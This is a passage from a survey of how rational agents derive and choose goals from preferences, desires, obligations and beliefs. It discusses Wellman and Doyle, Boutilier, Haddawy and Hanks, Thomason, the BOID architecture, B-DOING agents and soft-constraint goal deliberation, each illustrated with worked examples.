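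Wellman and Doyle prove that if neither $p$ nor $\neg p$ is a strict goal in some framing, then either the agent is indifferent about $p$ in every framing, or one framing makes $p$ a strict goal and another makes $\neg p$ one. But if $p$ is a goal in an "exact" framing, where every combination of values fits some possible outcome, it is a goal in all framings. Dependence on framing is therefore a problem mainly for things that are good in some circumstances and bad in others, like the raincoat.

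Wellman and Doyle suggest several repairs. The designer can build the condition into the goal, so that the goal is to wear a raincoat if it's raining, or consider only outcomes in which the owner is in the rain. The designer can also find a more basic goal, such as being dry. When there is one, it seems the best choice, because it explains why the owner wants a raincoat in the rain but not indoors. In Rafique and Huang's work, motivations explain preferred states in much the same way.

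In their 1994 version, Doyle and Wellman no longer rely on attributes. Instead, the designer directly specifies which outcomes count as alike in other respects when the agent compares given propositions. This is more general, but the designer still has to make the choice. Also, if there are too few outcomes, some may not be comparable. Doyle and Wellman imagine ranking people by height and weight, with taller and thinner ranked higher, when only five kinds of people exist: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. The last kind is lowest on both scales, but the method doesn't rank it against the others because none shares its height or weight. Adding short and trim people would make the ranking possible, since they would rank above short and fat people and below medium and trim people.

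### Splitting and combining goals

Planners routinely split goals into subgoals and combine goals into larger ones. Wellman and Doyle ask which of these operations produce genuine goals. If $p$ is a goal, then "$p$ and $q$" and "$p$ or $q$" are also goals, in a framing that holds $q$ fixed. The converse fails because "$p$ and $q$" can be a goal when neither part is.

Doyle and colleagues prove this with an ordering of four outcomes. To illustrate such an ordering, suppose the assistant considers carrying the furniture out of a room and shampooing the carpet. Doing both is best, and leaving the room alone is second. Carrying the furniture out without shampooing is third, because it fills the hall with chairs for nothing. Shampooing around the furniture is worst, because it leaves the furniture standing on a wet carpet. "Furniture out and carpet shampooed" is a goal here, but neither part is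 a goal on its own. Moving the furniture makes things worse if nobody shampoos the carpet, and shampooing makes things worse if the furniture is still in the room. If the assistant turns both parts into subgoals and the shampooing machine breaks down once the furniture is out, the residents are worse off than if it had never started.

Combining goals is safer. Doyle and colleagues, who call these goals "desires", prove that the disjunction of two desires is a desire if the two depend on separate basic facts. Their conjunction is also a desire if, in addition, each of the two is a basic fact, the negation of one, or a conjunction of these. Wellman and Doyle warn that an awkward framing can pair each outcome that satisfies both goals with an outcome that doesn't but is better in some other way, and then the conjunction is not a goal.

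Just as every logical truth was a goal in the logics of the previous section, every logical truth is a desire in this one, and so is every contradiction, though neither is a strict desire. The condition for a desire holds trivially in both cases because there are never two possible outcomes to compare, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. Doyle and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether any reasonable definition avoids this oddity.

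A planner that splits goals regardless either risks acting against the agent's preferences or in effect adds a new assumption about them. Doyle and Wellman still think splitting can be a reasonable way to start. For example, they say someone looking for the tallest, smartest Patagonian could reasonably begin with the tallest Patagonians and the smartest ones.

### What the goals leave out

At half past seven, with one machine working, the assistant can dry the carpet or clean the floor but not both. Setting costs aside for now, it should dry the carpet, which has a utility of 6, compared with 5 for cleaning the floor. Knowing only that both are goals is not enough to make this choice, because if we swap the two utilities in the table, both are still goals but the assistant should clean the floor.

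Wellman and Doyle deliberately leave out the commitment that comes with adopting a goal, so their "goals" are only preferred states in the terms of the earlier sections. An agent can use their definition to derive a list like the assistant's from a preference ordering, but it still has to select from that list.

Wellman and Doyle also work out how much of the preference ordering can be recovered from a list of goals. One outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals leave out. For exact framings, they prove that no other comparisons can be inferred, because preference orderings with the same goals can disagree about any other pair of outcomes.

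The rule is close to the one that Dignum and colleagues impose on desires, which settled 19 of the 28 pairs of evenings in the assistant's original example. With two goals, it settles every pair but one of the six, the carpet alone against the floor alone. The proportion falls quickly as goals are added. Ten goals give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, of which the rule settles 58,025, or about 11%. Even this assumes that the agent cares only about its goals. The unsettled pairs are also the ones that matter most in practice, because an agent needs a ranking mainly when it has to give something up and must know which loss is smaller.

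One can fill the gaps a few at a time. In the logic of Doyle and colleagues, "$p$ over $q$" means that the agent finds any outcome with $p$ and not $q$ at least as good as any outcome with $q$ and not $p$, other things equal. Adding "dry carpet over clean floor" to the two goals settles the sixth pair. This seems close to how people state their preferences, since they often start by saying what they want and say which part matters more only when asked. The comparison still doesn't give the size of the difference, which the assistant will need once drying the carpet and cleaning the floor take different amounts of time or effort.

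Relative desire is also not always transitive, so "$p$ over $q$" and "$q$ over $r$" do not always imply "$p$ over $r$". If $q$ is a logical truth, no outcome makes it false, so "$p$ over $q$" and "$q$ over $r$" both hold trivially for any $p$ and $r$. If transitivity always held, every proposition would therefore be desired over every other. Doyle and colleagues prove that it holds when $p$ and $r$ are basic facts or their negations and all three propositions depend on separate facts.

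### Conditional preferences

Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, keeps the whole ranking and derives goals from it for particular circumstances. He writes $I(B \mid A)$, "ideally $B$, given $A$", when $B$ is true in all the best outcomes in which $A$ is true. For example, a person might prefer coffee, but tea if the coffee urn is empty and a fresh pot will take a while. If it's late at night, they might prefer coffee after all. These preferences would contradict each other as unconditional goals, but they are consistent as conditional preferences because each describes the best outcomes under a different condition.

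The best evening in the assistant's table has both a dry carpet and a clean floor, so that is the ideal. If the assistant cannot have both, the best remaining outcome is a dry carpet and a floor that is not clean, so that becomes the ideal. This settles the choice that Wellman and Doyle's goals left open, but only because the assistant goes back to the ranking.

Boutilier describes the difference as one between "all else being normal" and all else being equal. Wellman and Doyle require a goal to be an improvement in every context, and Boutilier thinks few goals will meet that requirement. His own is weaker, so more goals meet it, but achieving one isn't guaranteed to be an improvement. In the furniture example, the best outcome has the furniture out and the carpet shampooed, so both are ideal, although neither is a goal for Wellman and Doyle. An assistant that moved the furniture out because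 it was ideal could still make things worse. But once the assistant learns that the shampooing machine is broken, the best outcome still possible has the furniture in its place, so that becomes the ideal. Doyle and Wellman also see an advantage in their own comparisons, which can express patterns that hold in all contexts, not just the most likely ones.

An agent cannot adopt everything ideal as a goal, because some of it is outside the agent's control. Suppose an agent ideally carries no umbrella, but ideally carries one if it rains. It follows that ideally it doesn't rain, because otherwise some of the best outcomes would be rainy and would include an umbrella. But the agent cannot control the rain. Boutilier therefore divides the basic facts into those the agent can control and those it cannot. The agent holds fixed what it cannot control, finds the best outcomes that remain, and takes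 as goals the controllable facts that are true in all of them.

When an agent derives goals from a preference ordering, it must hold fixed only the facts it cannot change. In one of Boutilier's examples, a robot prepares an office for someone who likes tea and a high thermostat setting on rainy days. It is going to rain, and the thermostat is low. If the robot considered only outcomes that agree with everything it knows, the thermostat would be low in all of them, so keeping it low would count as "ideal". Since the robot can turn the thermostat up, it should ignore the current setting and hold only the weather fixed.

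This works well if the agent knows all the relevant facts that it can't control. If it doesn't know whether it will rain, the method recommends leaving the umbrella at home, because the best possible outcome is a dry day without one. But that also allows the worst outcome, which is rain and no umbrella. Boutilier describes two policies for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. An optimistic agent compares actions by their best possible results and leaves the umbrella at home, while a cautious agent compares them by their worst possible results and takes it. He suggests optimism when a helpful partner controls the rest of the outcome, and caution when an opponent does. The weather is neither a partner nor an opponent, so a purely qualitative ranking doesn't determine which policy to use.

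Boutilier's agents also act on what is normally true as if it were certain, which can be dangerous. Someone who runs across a motorway normally reaches the other side and saves five minutes. If arriving earlier is better, running across becomes the goal, however bad an accident would be. Boutilier gives a limit on the resulting loss. If the agent's expectations are wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, outcomes of the same rank have the same utility, and $\Delta$ is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, then acting on the derived goals loses at most $\varepsilon\Delta$ in expected utility compared with the best available action. If the worst accident is as bad as losing 100,000 minutes and the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, the limit is about 100 minutes, far more than the five minutes saved. The method is reasonable when mistakes are rare and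 their consequences are not too bad.

Boutilier's method has the advantage of needing no numbers. He notes that calibrating a full utility function may require asking a person at least as many questions as there are possible worlds. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million possible worlds.

### Goals that an agent can partly satisfy

Haddawy and Hanks work in the opposite direction and build a utility function out of goals. A planner that has only a goal will try to maximise the probability of achieving it. Haddawy and Hanks proved in 1990 that this is guaranteed to agree with maximising expected utility only if utility takes just two values, a high one for all successes and a low one for all failures. Most errands don't meet this condition. Someone who asks for three library books would still like the other two if another reader has borrowed the third, but a planner whose only goal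 is to bring all three has no reason to bring two.

In their model, each goal $i$ has a function $U_i$ from 0 to 1 for how far an outcome satisfies it. Another function, $U_r$, covers resources such as time, fuel and money. In the simplest case, the total is a weighted sum:

$$U = k_1U_1 + \dots + k_nU_n + k_rU_r$$

The weights $k$ determine how much of one goal the agent would give up for another, or for a saving in resources. A goal's own function can have several levels. If the goal is to put block B on a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might score 0.7, and not putting it on any block scores 0. Some goals allow no partial credit. If a truck must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., a loaded truck without fuel scores 0.

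A goal can also be partially satisfied by being achieved late. Haddawy and Hanks consider the goal of delivering four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse by a deadline, where late deliveries lose value each minute and are worthless after forty minutes. They compare two plans that each deliver only two tons. The first delivers both tons at the deadline with probability 1/2, and otherwise delivers one on time and the other a minute late. The second delivers both at the deadline with probability 0.4, and otherwise delivers both a minute late. An all-or-nothing goal of four tons would not distinguish between these plans, since both fail to achieve it. In Haddawy and Hanks's model, the first is slightly better because more of the tomatoes are likely to arrive at the deadline.

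The model assumes that goals and resources are "mutually utility independent". Roughly, the agent's preferences about some of them, including preferences between gambles, do not depend on the levels of the rest. The agent can value goals independently even when it cannot achieve them all together. For example, a truck may have to be at the depot by noon and also be clean, when the only road is muddy and the depot has nowhere to wash it.

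Where values interact, Haddawy and Hanks combine the interacting parts into a single goal. The carpet is worth 6 and the floor 5, but together they are worth 10 rather than 11, so they interact slightly. They would form one goal with a weight of 10 and four levels: 0 for neither, 0.5 for the floor alone, 0.6 for the carpet alone and 1 for both. This goal includes the comparison that the two separate goals lacked. It is a small utility function, but it still specifies the states to bring about, so a planner can use it to look for relevant actions.

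The designer has to specify less than a full utility function, but still a good deal. The model needs $n + 1$ weights, two functions for each goal (one for how fully the agent satisfies it and one for when), and at least one function for resources. Haddawy and Hanks admit that whether the independence assumptions are reasonable is subjective and depends on the problem and the person.

### Choosing goals before plans

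Many agents choose in two stages, first selecting goals and then looking for plans to achieve them, as in the model of Dignum and colleagues. In one-stage choice, the agent compares whole plans, including the resources they require. The two methods can lead to different choices when some plans require more resources than others.

Suppose that the actions needed to dry the carpet subtract 4 from the assistant's utility, and those needed to clean the floor subtract 1. The assistant can still do only one of them. A two-stage assistant compares 6 with 5 and selects the carpet. It then finds the way to dry it that subtracts the least, and ends up with $6 - 4 = 2$. A one-stage assistant compares this 2 with $5 - 1 = 4$ and cleans the floor. The two-stage assistant gets half as much utility even though it made no mistake at either stage.

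Defining a goal as something better "other things equal" doesn't prevent this problem, because the resources used are among the things held equal. A dry carpet is better than a damp one if both take the same resources, but drying the carpet takes more than leaving it damp. Wellman and Doyle themselves note that achieving a goal may not raise expected utility, because of what comes with it. A designer could try to subtract the value of the resources needed to reach each state before the assistant selects its goals. But those resources depend on the plan, and a two-stage agent doesn't have a plan yet.

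The usual defence of two-stage choice is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If the assistant has ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion plans of ten steps. With a goal, the assistant can avoid looking at most of them. It can work backwards from "carpet dry" to actions that dry carpets, then to whatever those actions require, and stop when it has a plan that works. Haddawy and Hanks point out that a planner that could only tell which of two outcomes was better would have to construct two complete plans, work out all their possible outcomes, discard the worse plan and repeat. It would not know how to improve a plan, and could not judge one before it was complete.

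The exponential growth is a good reason not to compare every plan, but it doesn't justify ignoring costs when selecting goals. In the example, the assistant needs only the lowest-cost plan for each of two goals. Finding the second plan is worthwhile if the search costs less than the 2 units it gains. Rosie the repair robot faced the same kind of trade-off when deciding whether to reconsider. This approach doesn't scale far either, because ten preferred states can form 1,024 sets of goals, and an agent can't plan for each set just to find out what it costs.

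Rough estimates offer a middle way between the two methods. Haddawy and Hanks describe a planner, DRIPS, that starts with abstract plans and gives each a range of expected utility. It narrows these ranges by making the plans more specific step by step, and discards a plan when its range lies wholly below that of another. Suppose the assistant knows only that drying the carpet costs between 3 and 5 and that cleaning the floor costs between 0.5 and 1.5. The carpet is then worth between 1 and 3 after costs, and the floor between 3.5 and 4.5, so the assistant can rule out every plan for drying the carpet without working out any of them in detail. In a tomato-delivery example from Haddawy and Hanks, a similar comparison of parts of plans reduced 41 possible plans to 13. The savings depend on estimates precise enough that the ranges don't overlap. If drying the carpet might cost anything from 1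 to 5, the ranges overlap and the assistant has to plan further.

Boutilier encounters the same problem with ability. To select sensible goals, an agent has to know what it can achieve, but it may have to plan to find that out, and it needs goals in order to plan. He avoids this circularity by giving the agent a rough idea of its abilities in advance. For example, it might assume that it can arrange a lift to work and can bring an umbrella, and that neither interferes with the other. The agent derives goals from these assumptions and passes them to a planner. If the planner finds that the goals are not jointly feasible, the agent adds this to what it knows and derives new goals. The planner reports only failures, but the assistant in the example would need it to report costs as well, since drying the carpet was feasible but too expensive.

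People also revise their goals in this way, and what they learn sometimes goes beyond what a goal would require them to give up. For example, a man might tell a financial adviser that he wants to retire at 60. He is restless at work and worried about his health, but he also values his salary and benefits, and he has become more nervous about financial risk. The adviser describes several ways his retirement could go, whereas an adviser who chose in two stages would accept the goal and look for the best way to fund it. The man likes none of the possibilities and, when asked, has no particular reason for choosing 60. His reasons for keeping the salary turn out to be much stronger than his reasons for leaving early, and he learns that many people who retire early are also restless and dissatisfied. He decides to change nothing for at least five years and to try harder to enjoy his job.

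Retiring at 60 might still have been a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, since he might well have preferred to be retired if his income, health and peace of mind were the same. But retirement would have changed his income and might have done nothing for his restlessness, so the goal was a poor guide to what he should do. He also could not have given the adviser a full preference ordering from which to derive better goals, because he had never compared most of the possible outcomes, and the weight he gave to some of his reasons changed during the conversation.

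## How are conflicts among desires, duties and beliefs resolved into goals?

The man who gave up his plan to retire at 60 compared his reasons with an adviser and changed his mind as he went. A program that has desires and duties, but no complete ranking of outcomes, needs a fixed procedure for weighing them. Most proposed procedures treat each desire or duty as a rule with exceptions, and they differ mainly in how they determine which rule gives way when two conflict.

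### Desires as default rules

A default rule holds unless something contradicts it. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010, a later version of a 2000 paper) gives the example of a porch light. Thomason has a reason to believe that the light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off, and a reason to believe that it is on, because it was on when he last looked. His daughter is reliable, so all things considered he believes that it is off.

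Thomason proposes that desires work the same way. He calls a desire that may still be overridden a "wish", and a desire that is not overridden a "want". Wishes correspond to preferred states, and wants correspond to goals.

In his notation, $A \overset{B}{\hookrightarrow} C$ means "given $A$, believe $C$ unless something rules it out", and $A \overset{D}{\hookrightarrow} C$ is the same kind of rule for a desire. The agent starts with what it is certain of and applies rules until it can apply no more. The result is an "extension", a set of conclusions that the agent could reasonably reach. When rules clash, there may be several extensions, depending on which rule the agent applies first.

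Take a hiker who thinks it will rain, thinks that rain will make her wet, and would not like to get wet:

$$\top \overset{B}{\hookrightarrow} \text{rain} \qquad \text{rain} \overset{B}{\hookrightarrow} \text{wet} \qquad \text{rain} \overset{D}{\hookrightarrow} \neg\text{wet}$$

Here $\top$ is a condition that always holds. If beliefs and desires had equal standing, there would be two extensions, and in one the hiker would conclude that she will stay dry because she wants to. Thomason excludes this as wishful thinking. In his logic, a desire rule cannot apply when belief rules whose conditions already hold imply the opposite. That leaves one extension, in which it rains and she gets wet.

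Without this restriction, an agent could also "achieve" a goal by doing nothing. Suppose an agent is away from home, believes its umbrella is at home, and wants the umbrella in an hour. It could plan to wait an hour and conclude that it will then have the umbrella because it wants it.

Putting beliefs first does not always prevent wishful thinking. Suppose someone would like decaffeinated coffee, believes they can have it only if it is available, and has no belief about whether it is. Nothing blocks the desire rule, so "have decaf" goes into the extension. The belief rule then adds "decaf is available", so the person concludes that there is decaf only because they want some.

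Thomason closes this gap by adding plans. An extension now also lists the steps of a plan, and he keeps the extension only if everything in it follows from the agent's beliefs and those steps. "Have decaf" must follow from ordering decaf and believing that it is available. An agent with no belief about whether decaf is available gets no plan, which seems too strict, since the agent could ask. Thomason suggests extending the logic with actions that gather information.

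Because the agent builds goals and plans together, it can also drop a desire when planning shows that satisfying it would cost too much. Thomason's example is a traveller who works out the fares for a long-awaited holiday and decides to visit fewer places. The two-stage agents of the previous section would have fixed the itinerary before working out the fares.

The logic does not settle every conflict between desires. Once the hiker is wet, she would like to walk home and change into dry clothes, but she would also like to avoid the extra two hours of walking. The logic allows both plans that involve walking home to change and plans that involve hiking on in wet clothes. Thomason thinks a logic should only make such a choice apparent, and he leaves the decision to a comparison of utilities. He doubts that utility theory would handle this case well, since its methods work best when similar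 decisions recur and there are good scales for measuring what is at stake.

Conflicting beliefs can also produce several extensions, but the agent must not pick among these by preference. In one of Thomason's examples, an agent wants the top of block $c$ clear. It has one reason to believe that block $a$ is on $c$ and another to believe that block $b$ is. The agent moves $a$ in one extension and $b$ in the other. If it chose between them by utility, it might choose a plan that rests on a false assumption, which would be wishful thinking again. If a failed attempt does no harm, the agent can try one plan and then the other. When both beliefs and desires conflict, Thomason recommends settling on the most plausible beliefs first and only then comparing utilities.

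### The BOID procedure

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adopts Thomason's defaults and adds rules for intentions and for obligations, which include norms. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Conflicts can arise within any one of the four or among any combination of them, which makes 15 types. A person who ought to be honest and polite but cannot be both has a conflict within obligations. A person who intends to visit their mother-in-law but finds that the car has broken down has a conflict between an intention and a belief.

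Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, describe a version in which every rule has a priority number. The agent generates its goals as follows:

1. It starts with one candidate set, which contains its observations. No rule can override these.
2. It finds the rules that it can apply to the set. A rule is applicable if its condition follows from the set and the set implies neither the rule's conclusion nor the negation of that conclusion.
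3. It applies the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion to the set. If several rules tie for the highest priority, it makes one copy of the set for each and adds a different conclusion to each copy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every set until no rule is applicable.

Their main example is an agent that intends to attend a conference in Washington. It is under an obligation to take a cheap room, it would like a room near the conference site, and it believes that no room is both. Five rules describe the situation:

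| Rule | Kind | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| If going and the room is cheap, it is not near the site | Belief | 5 |
| If going and the room is near the site, it is not cheap | Belief | 4 |
| Go to Washington | Intention | 3 |
| If going, take a cheap room | Obligation | 2 |
| If going, take a room near the site | Desire | 1 |

An agent that has made no observations starts with an empty set. The other four rules depend on going to Washington, so the agent can apply only the intention, which gives {going}. The obligation and the desire are now both applicable, and the obligation has the higher priority, so the set becomes {going, cheap}. The desire is still applicable, but so is the first belief, which has a higher priority, 5. The agent therefore adds "not near the site", which contradicts the desire and makes it inapplicable. The agent goes to Washington and takes a cheap room away from the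 site. Dastani and van der Torre call this a social agent.

Swapping the priorities of the obligation and the desire makes the agent selfish. It applies the desire first and gets {going, near}. The second belief then adds "not cheap", which blocks the obligation. If the obligation and the desire have equal priority, the agent makes two copies of {going} and ends with two candidate sets, one for each room. (The table follows the order that Dastani and van der Torre describe for the social agent. The numbers printed in their paper put the desire above the obligation, which would give the selfish result.)

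The example also shows why beliefs need the highest priorities. If the obligation and the desire both outranked the beliefs, the agent would add "cheap" and "near" before it applied either belief. Both beliefs would then contradict the set, so neither would be applicable, and the agent would look for a room that it believes does not exist.

A candidate set contains expectations as well as goals. The social agent's set includes "not near the site", which the agent only expects, as the dental patient expects pain. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) use the dentist example in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* to explain why a set of desires should not automatically include beliefs. A planner that receives the candidate set needs to identify which conclusions came from beliefs, so that it looks for a cheap room without trying to find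 a distant one.

BOID is also vulnerable to the decaf problem. An agent that wants decaf, and believes it can have decaf only if some is available, would again conclude that some is available. Thomason's solution was to check each extension against a plan, but BOID agents plan only after generating goals. Dastani and van der Torre say that the agent should select another set of goals if it cannot turn the first into a sequence of actions, but they leave the details to future work.

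### Agent types

Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that put beliefs first, and call agents of these types realistic. They name each type by its order, so a BIOD agent puts beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. Agents are social if obligations outrank desires (BIOD, BOID and BODI) and selfish if desires outrank obligations (BIDO, BDIO and BDOI).

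The rank of intentions determines how easily the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it is obliged to visit its mother. A BIOD agent goes to the cinema and a BOID agent visits its mother, although both are social. Broersen and colleagues call an agent stable, or "simple-minded", if its intentions outrank both its desires and its obligations. They defend this order by arguing that intentions are meant to provide stability, but allow exceptions when the agent reconsiders an intention.

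Such an ordering ranks whole categories and ignores amounts. The social agent in Washington would take the cheap room even if it saved only one dollar and was two hours from the site. Dastani and van der Torre let the designer split a category, so that some obligations outrank some desires while other desires outrank other obligations. The designer could then rank avoiding a long journey above saving a little money, but would have to anticipate that comparison and write separate rules for it.

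Priorities can also make the agent decide before it has considered all the consequences. Broersen and colleagues discuss Al, who is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris but cannot do both. If Al is not going to do Bob's task, a norm requires him to tell Bob. This duty arises only after Al has decided against Bob's task, so a procedure that looks only at the two conflicting obligations will miss it. The duty should still affect the decision, because even if Bob's task is trivial, Al would seem unreliable if he neither did it nor told Bob.

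For this reason the agent in BOID builds complete candidate sets before it selects one. One set contains the task for Bob, and the other contains the task for Chris and a message to Bob. The agent builds both sets only if the two obligations have equal priority. If one ranks higher, the agent applies it first and never builds the other set. When the priorities are equal, the agent cannot use them to choose between the sets, so Broersen and colleagues add a separate selection component, which needs its own criterion.

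### Three orders for one book

Dignum and colleagues describe B-DOING agents, which rank possible worlds in several ways at once. Desires rank worlds by how desirable they are, obligations by the penalties for breaking them, and norms by the benefit to society. The agent then has to combine the rankings.

In their example, a user asks a software agent to buy a book as cheaply as possible. The agent finds the book on Amazon for $40, bids $35 for a copy on eBay, and promises to buy through a broker called El Cheapo if the broker can get a price under $30. The user then says that the book must arrive by Monday, so the agent orders from Amazon. At that moment it wins the eBay auction, and El Cheapo reports a copy for $28. The agent now owes $103 for three copies, but the user needs only one and can spend no more than $50.

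Even the two cheapest copies would cost $63 together, so the agent can pay only one seller. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, although Amazon may waive the fee for a regular customer. Failing to pay on eBay costs no money but damages the agent's public reputation. Letting El Cheapo down causes some hassle and damages the agent's reputation with that seller only.

| Seller paid | Total cost | Consequences for the other two orders |
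|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Bad public reputation on eBay, hassle with El Cheapo |
| eBay | $45 | $10 fee to Amazon, hassle with El Cheapo |
| El Cheapo | $38 | $10 fee to Amazon, bad public reputation on eBay |

Dignum and colleagues judge that the penalties favour paying Amazon. Under the norms, an agent should keep all its commitments if possible and put public ones first if not, which favours eBay. The desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, which is still $2 cheaper than Amazon after the fee.

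Combining several rankings into one is a familiar problem in the theory of voting. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that, with at least three options, no method can meet all of the following mild conditions for every possible set of rankings. The combined ranking must be complete and transitive. It must place one option strictly above another whenever every separate ranking does. Its ordering of any two options must depend only on how the separate rankings order those two. No single ranking may always prevail. Dignum and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Doyle and Wellman that extends the theorem from voters to the preferences of a single agent.

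The book case can show how the problem arises. Dignum and colleagues give only the favourite of each ranking, so suppose the full rankings are these:

- Penalties: Amazon, eBay, El Cheapo
- Norms: eBay, El Cheapo, Amazon
- Desires: El Cheapo, Amazon, eBay

Amazon ranks above eBay on penalties and desires, eBay ranks above El Cheapo on penalties and norms, and El Cheapo ranks above Amazon on norms and desires. Majority choice between pairs therefore produces a cycle. If Amazon ranked second on norms instead of last, it would beat both of the others. The outcome can depend on second choices even when the three first choices stay the same.

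One way to resolve the conflict is to always apply the same ranking. A "dutiful" agent ranks obligations over norms and norms over desires, so it pays Amazon. A "social" agent ranks norms first and pays eBay, and a "hedonistic" agent ranks desires first and orders from El Cheapo. BOID's agent types also use fixed rankings, though its social agent ranks obligations over desires. BOID's types alone would not settle the book case, because the main conflict is among three obligations, and the agent would also need priorities within that category.

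Another way to resolve conflicts is to put all three rankings on a common scale and add them up, so that a very strong desire can outweigh a minor obligation. Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would be the same in every situation. Gaining $10 matters less to someone with a high income, and an obligation matters more when the agent knows and trusts the person it is owed to. This is a good objection to fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out utility functions in general, since they can take income and trust into account.

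They prefer simple rules of thumb and offer two, which they admit are oversimplified. Under the first, if no norms or obligations apply, or if those that apply favour the same option as the desires, the agent should choose one of its most preferred desires. Under the second, the agent should choose an option that at least two of the three rankings favour. They defend the second rule case by case. For instance, if obligations and norms both conflict with a desire, the agent should comply with them, because other agents might otherwise impose sanctions that hamper its later goals.

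If the choice were only between Amazon and eBay, the result under the second rule would depend on the cancellation fee. With the fee, eBay costs $45 and Amazon $40, so penalties and desires both favour Amazon. If Amazon waived the fee, eBay would cost $35, and norms and desires would both favour eBay.

When all three sellers are available, each ranking puts a different one first, so the second rule gives no answer. Dignum and colleagues suggest two fallbacks. The agent can use a fixed order of priority, such as obligations, then norms, then desires, which would lead it to pay Amazon. This requires little reasoning but ignores how serious the consequences are. Or the agent can work out the state each choice would lead to, and compare the states by score. If it orders from El Cheapo, for example, it will have paid the lowest price and a fine, and will have a bad reputation on eBay. Dignum and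 colleagues do not say how to calculate the scores, and a score that covers both fines and reputations seems to need the common scale they wanted to avoid.

In the end, their agent does not have to choose. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee and offers to pay on eBay, but discovers that the seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It then orders from El Cheapo and satisfies all its desires, obligations and norms. This is sensible, but none of the rules would lead the agent to do it, because they all treat the three options and their penalties as fixed.

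### Degrees of possibility and soft constraints

The belief rules in BOID either exclude a combination or allow it. Possibility theory grades beliefs instead. Each possible state $\omega$ gets a number $\pi(\omega)$ from 0, for impossible, to 1, for not at all surprising. A proposition is as possible as the least surprising state in which it is true:

$$\Pi(A) = \max_{\omega \in A} \pi(\omega)$$

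If an agent has no idea whether it will rain, both rain and no rain can have possibility 1, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1. For agents that reason with possibilities, *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2014) gives algorithms that select goals from incomplete and imprecise information in a changing world. The algorithms are equivalent to an earlier possibilistic model but can be implemented efficiently.

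When desires and possibilities have degrees, an agent can rule out goals whose possibility falls below a cutoff and adopt the one it desires most among the rest. In the conference example, suppose a room that is both cheap and near the site has possibility 0.2, while a cheap distant room and an expensive nearby one each have possibility 1. The agent wants a room that is both cheap and near to degree 0.9, a nearby room to degree 0.7 and a cheap one to degree 0.5. Someone has to choose the cutoff, and the choice affects the goal. With a cutoff of 0.5, the agent adopts the goal of a nearby room. With a cutoff of 0.2, it looks for a room that is both cheap and near. A strong desire cannot make up for a possibility below the cutoff, so this is a graded version of Thomason's ban on wishful thinking.

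Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, grade the agent's decisions instead of its beliefs. COP stands for constraint optimisation problem, in which a program looks for the best values of variables subject to constraints. The program can violate a soft constraint for a penalty. The variables are the agent's post-decision beliefs, desires, candidate goals, adopted goals and intentions. The agent can change them in specified ways, for instance by adopting, rejecting, suspending, modifying or dropping a goal.

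Adopted goals are usually required to be consistent and feasible, but they should also be reasonable, which depends on background knowledge. If an office worker asks an assistant to buy a laptop and asks again the next day, the two requests may be consistent and affordable, but the worker has probably forgotten the first one. The assistant should check before buying a second laptop.

When a new goal would violate these conditions, the agent can reject that goal or an old one, but it can also modify a current goal or act to remove the obstacle to the new one. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) still describes the standard BDI model as one that filters desires into intentions. Thangarajah and colleagues think filtering puts too much emphasis on the agent's current goals.

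In their worked example, an assistant is buying a laptop for its user and has booked a trip to the CP conference. The purchase is 90% complete and the trip 25%. The user now asks to attend a second conference, AAMAS, in Europe, and gives it high priority, but the user's remaining $850 won't cover it. The assistant could refuse the new request, drop the laptop or the CP trip, shorten the CP trip by skipping the workshops, or apply for a travel grant. The user has told it not to drop any intention.

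The assistant scores each possible next state $s$ by

$$F(s) = v(s) + f(s)$$

where $v(s)$ measures how well the state satisfies the soft constraints and $f(s)$ is the sum of the weights of the adopted goals. In the solution, it shortens the CP trip and adopts the goal of applying for a grant. Attending AAMAS remains a candidate goal, which the assistant can adopt if it gets the grant. Changing the CP trip incurs a cancellation penalty, but this assistant leaves the cost of changes out of its score. Thangarajah and colleagues give no numerical weights for the goals, so the example does not show how far the weights could change before the answer did.

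Applying for a grant is the same kind of move as the book-buying agent's negotiation with Amazon. Here the procedure itself can find the move, but only if someone has listed such moves in advance. Thangarajah and colleagues say that working out how a goal can be modified depends heavily on what the agent is used for.

The model scores each soft constraint from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest score as $v(s)$. A state where one piece of the user's advice scores 0.4 therefore gets the same $v$ as a state where five pieces do, if the remaining scores are higher. Adding $v$ and $f$ also treats a point of satisfied advice as worth as much as a point of goal weight. An agent can avoid this assumption by comparing $v$ first and using $f$ only to break ties, but then even a slight improvement in $v$ outweighs any number of goals.

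Thangarajah and colleagues list other factors that could affect how committed an agent is to a goal, including deadlines, penalties, the chance of success and the effort spent so far. Including past effort is questionable. A laptop purchase that is 90% complete is worth finishing if the remaining 10% costs less than the laptop is worth, regardless of the effort already spent. They list the remaining cost separately, so an agent that counted both would sometimes continue with a goal merely because it had already done a lot of work on it.

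The possibilistic model helps an agent that does not know whether a goal is achievable, while the soft-constraint model helps one that knows its options but has to give something up. The soft-constraint model requires more numbers, and Thangarajah and colleagues leave open how to establish the relative importance of goals. They also say that researchers still need to find out whether an agent that must react quickly has time to solve a soft-constraint problem in its decision cycle.

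### Who sets the priorities?

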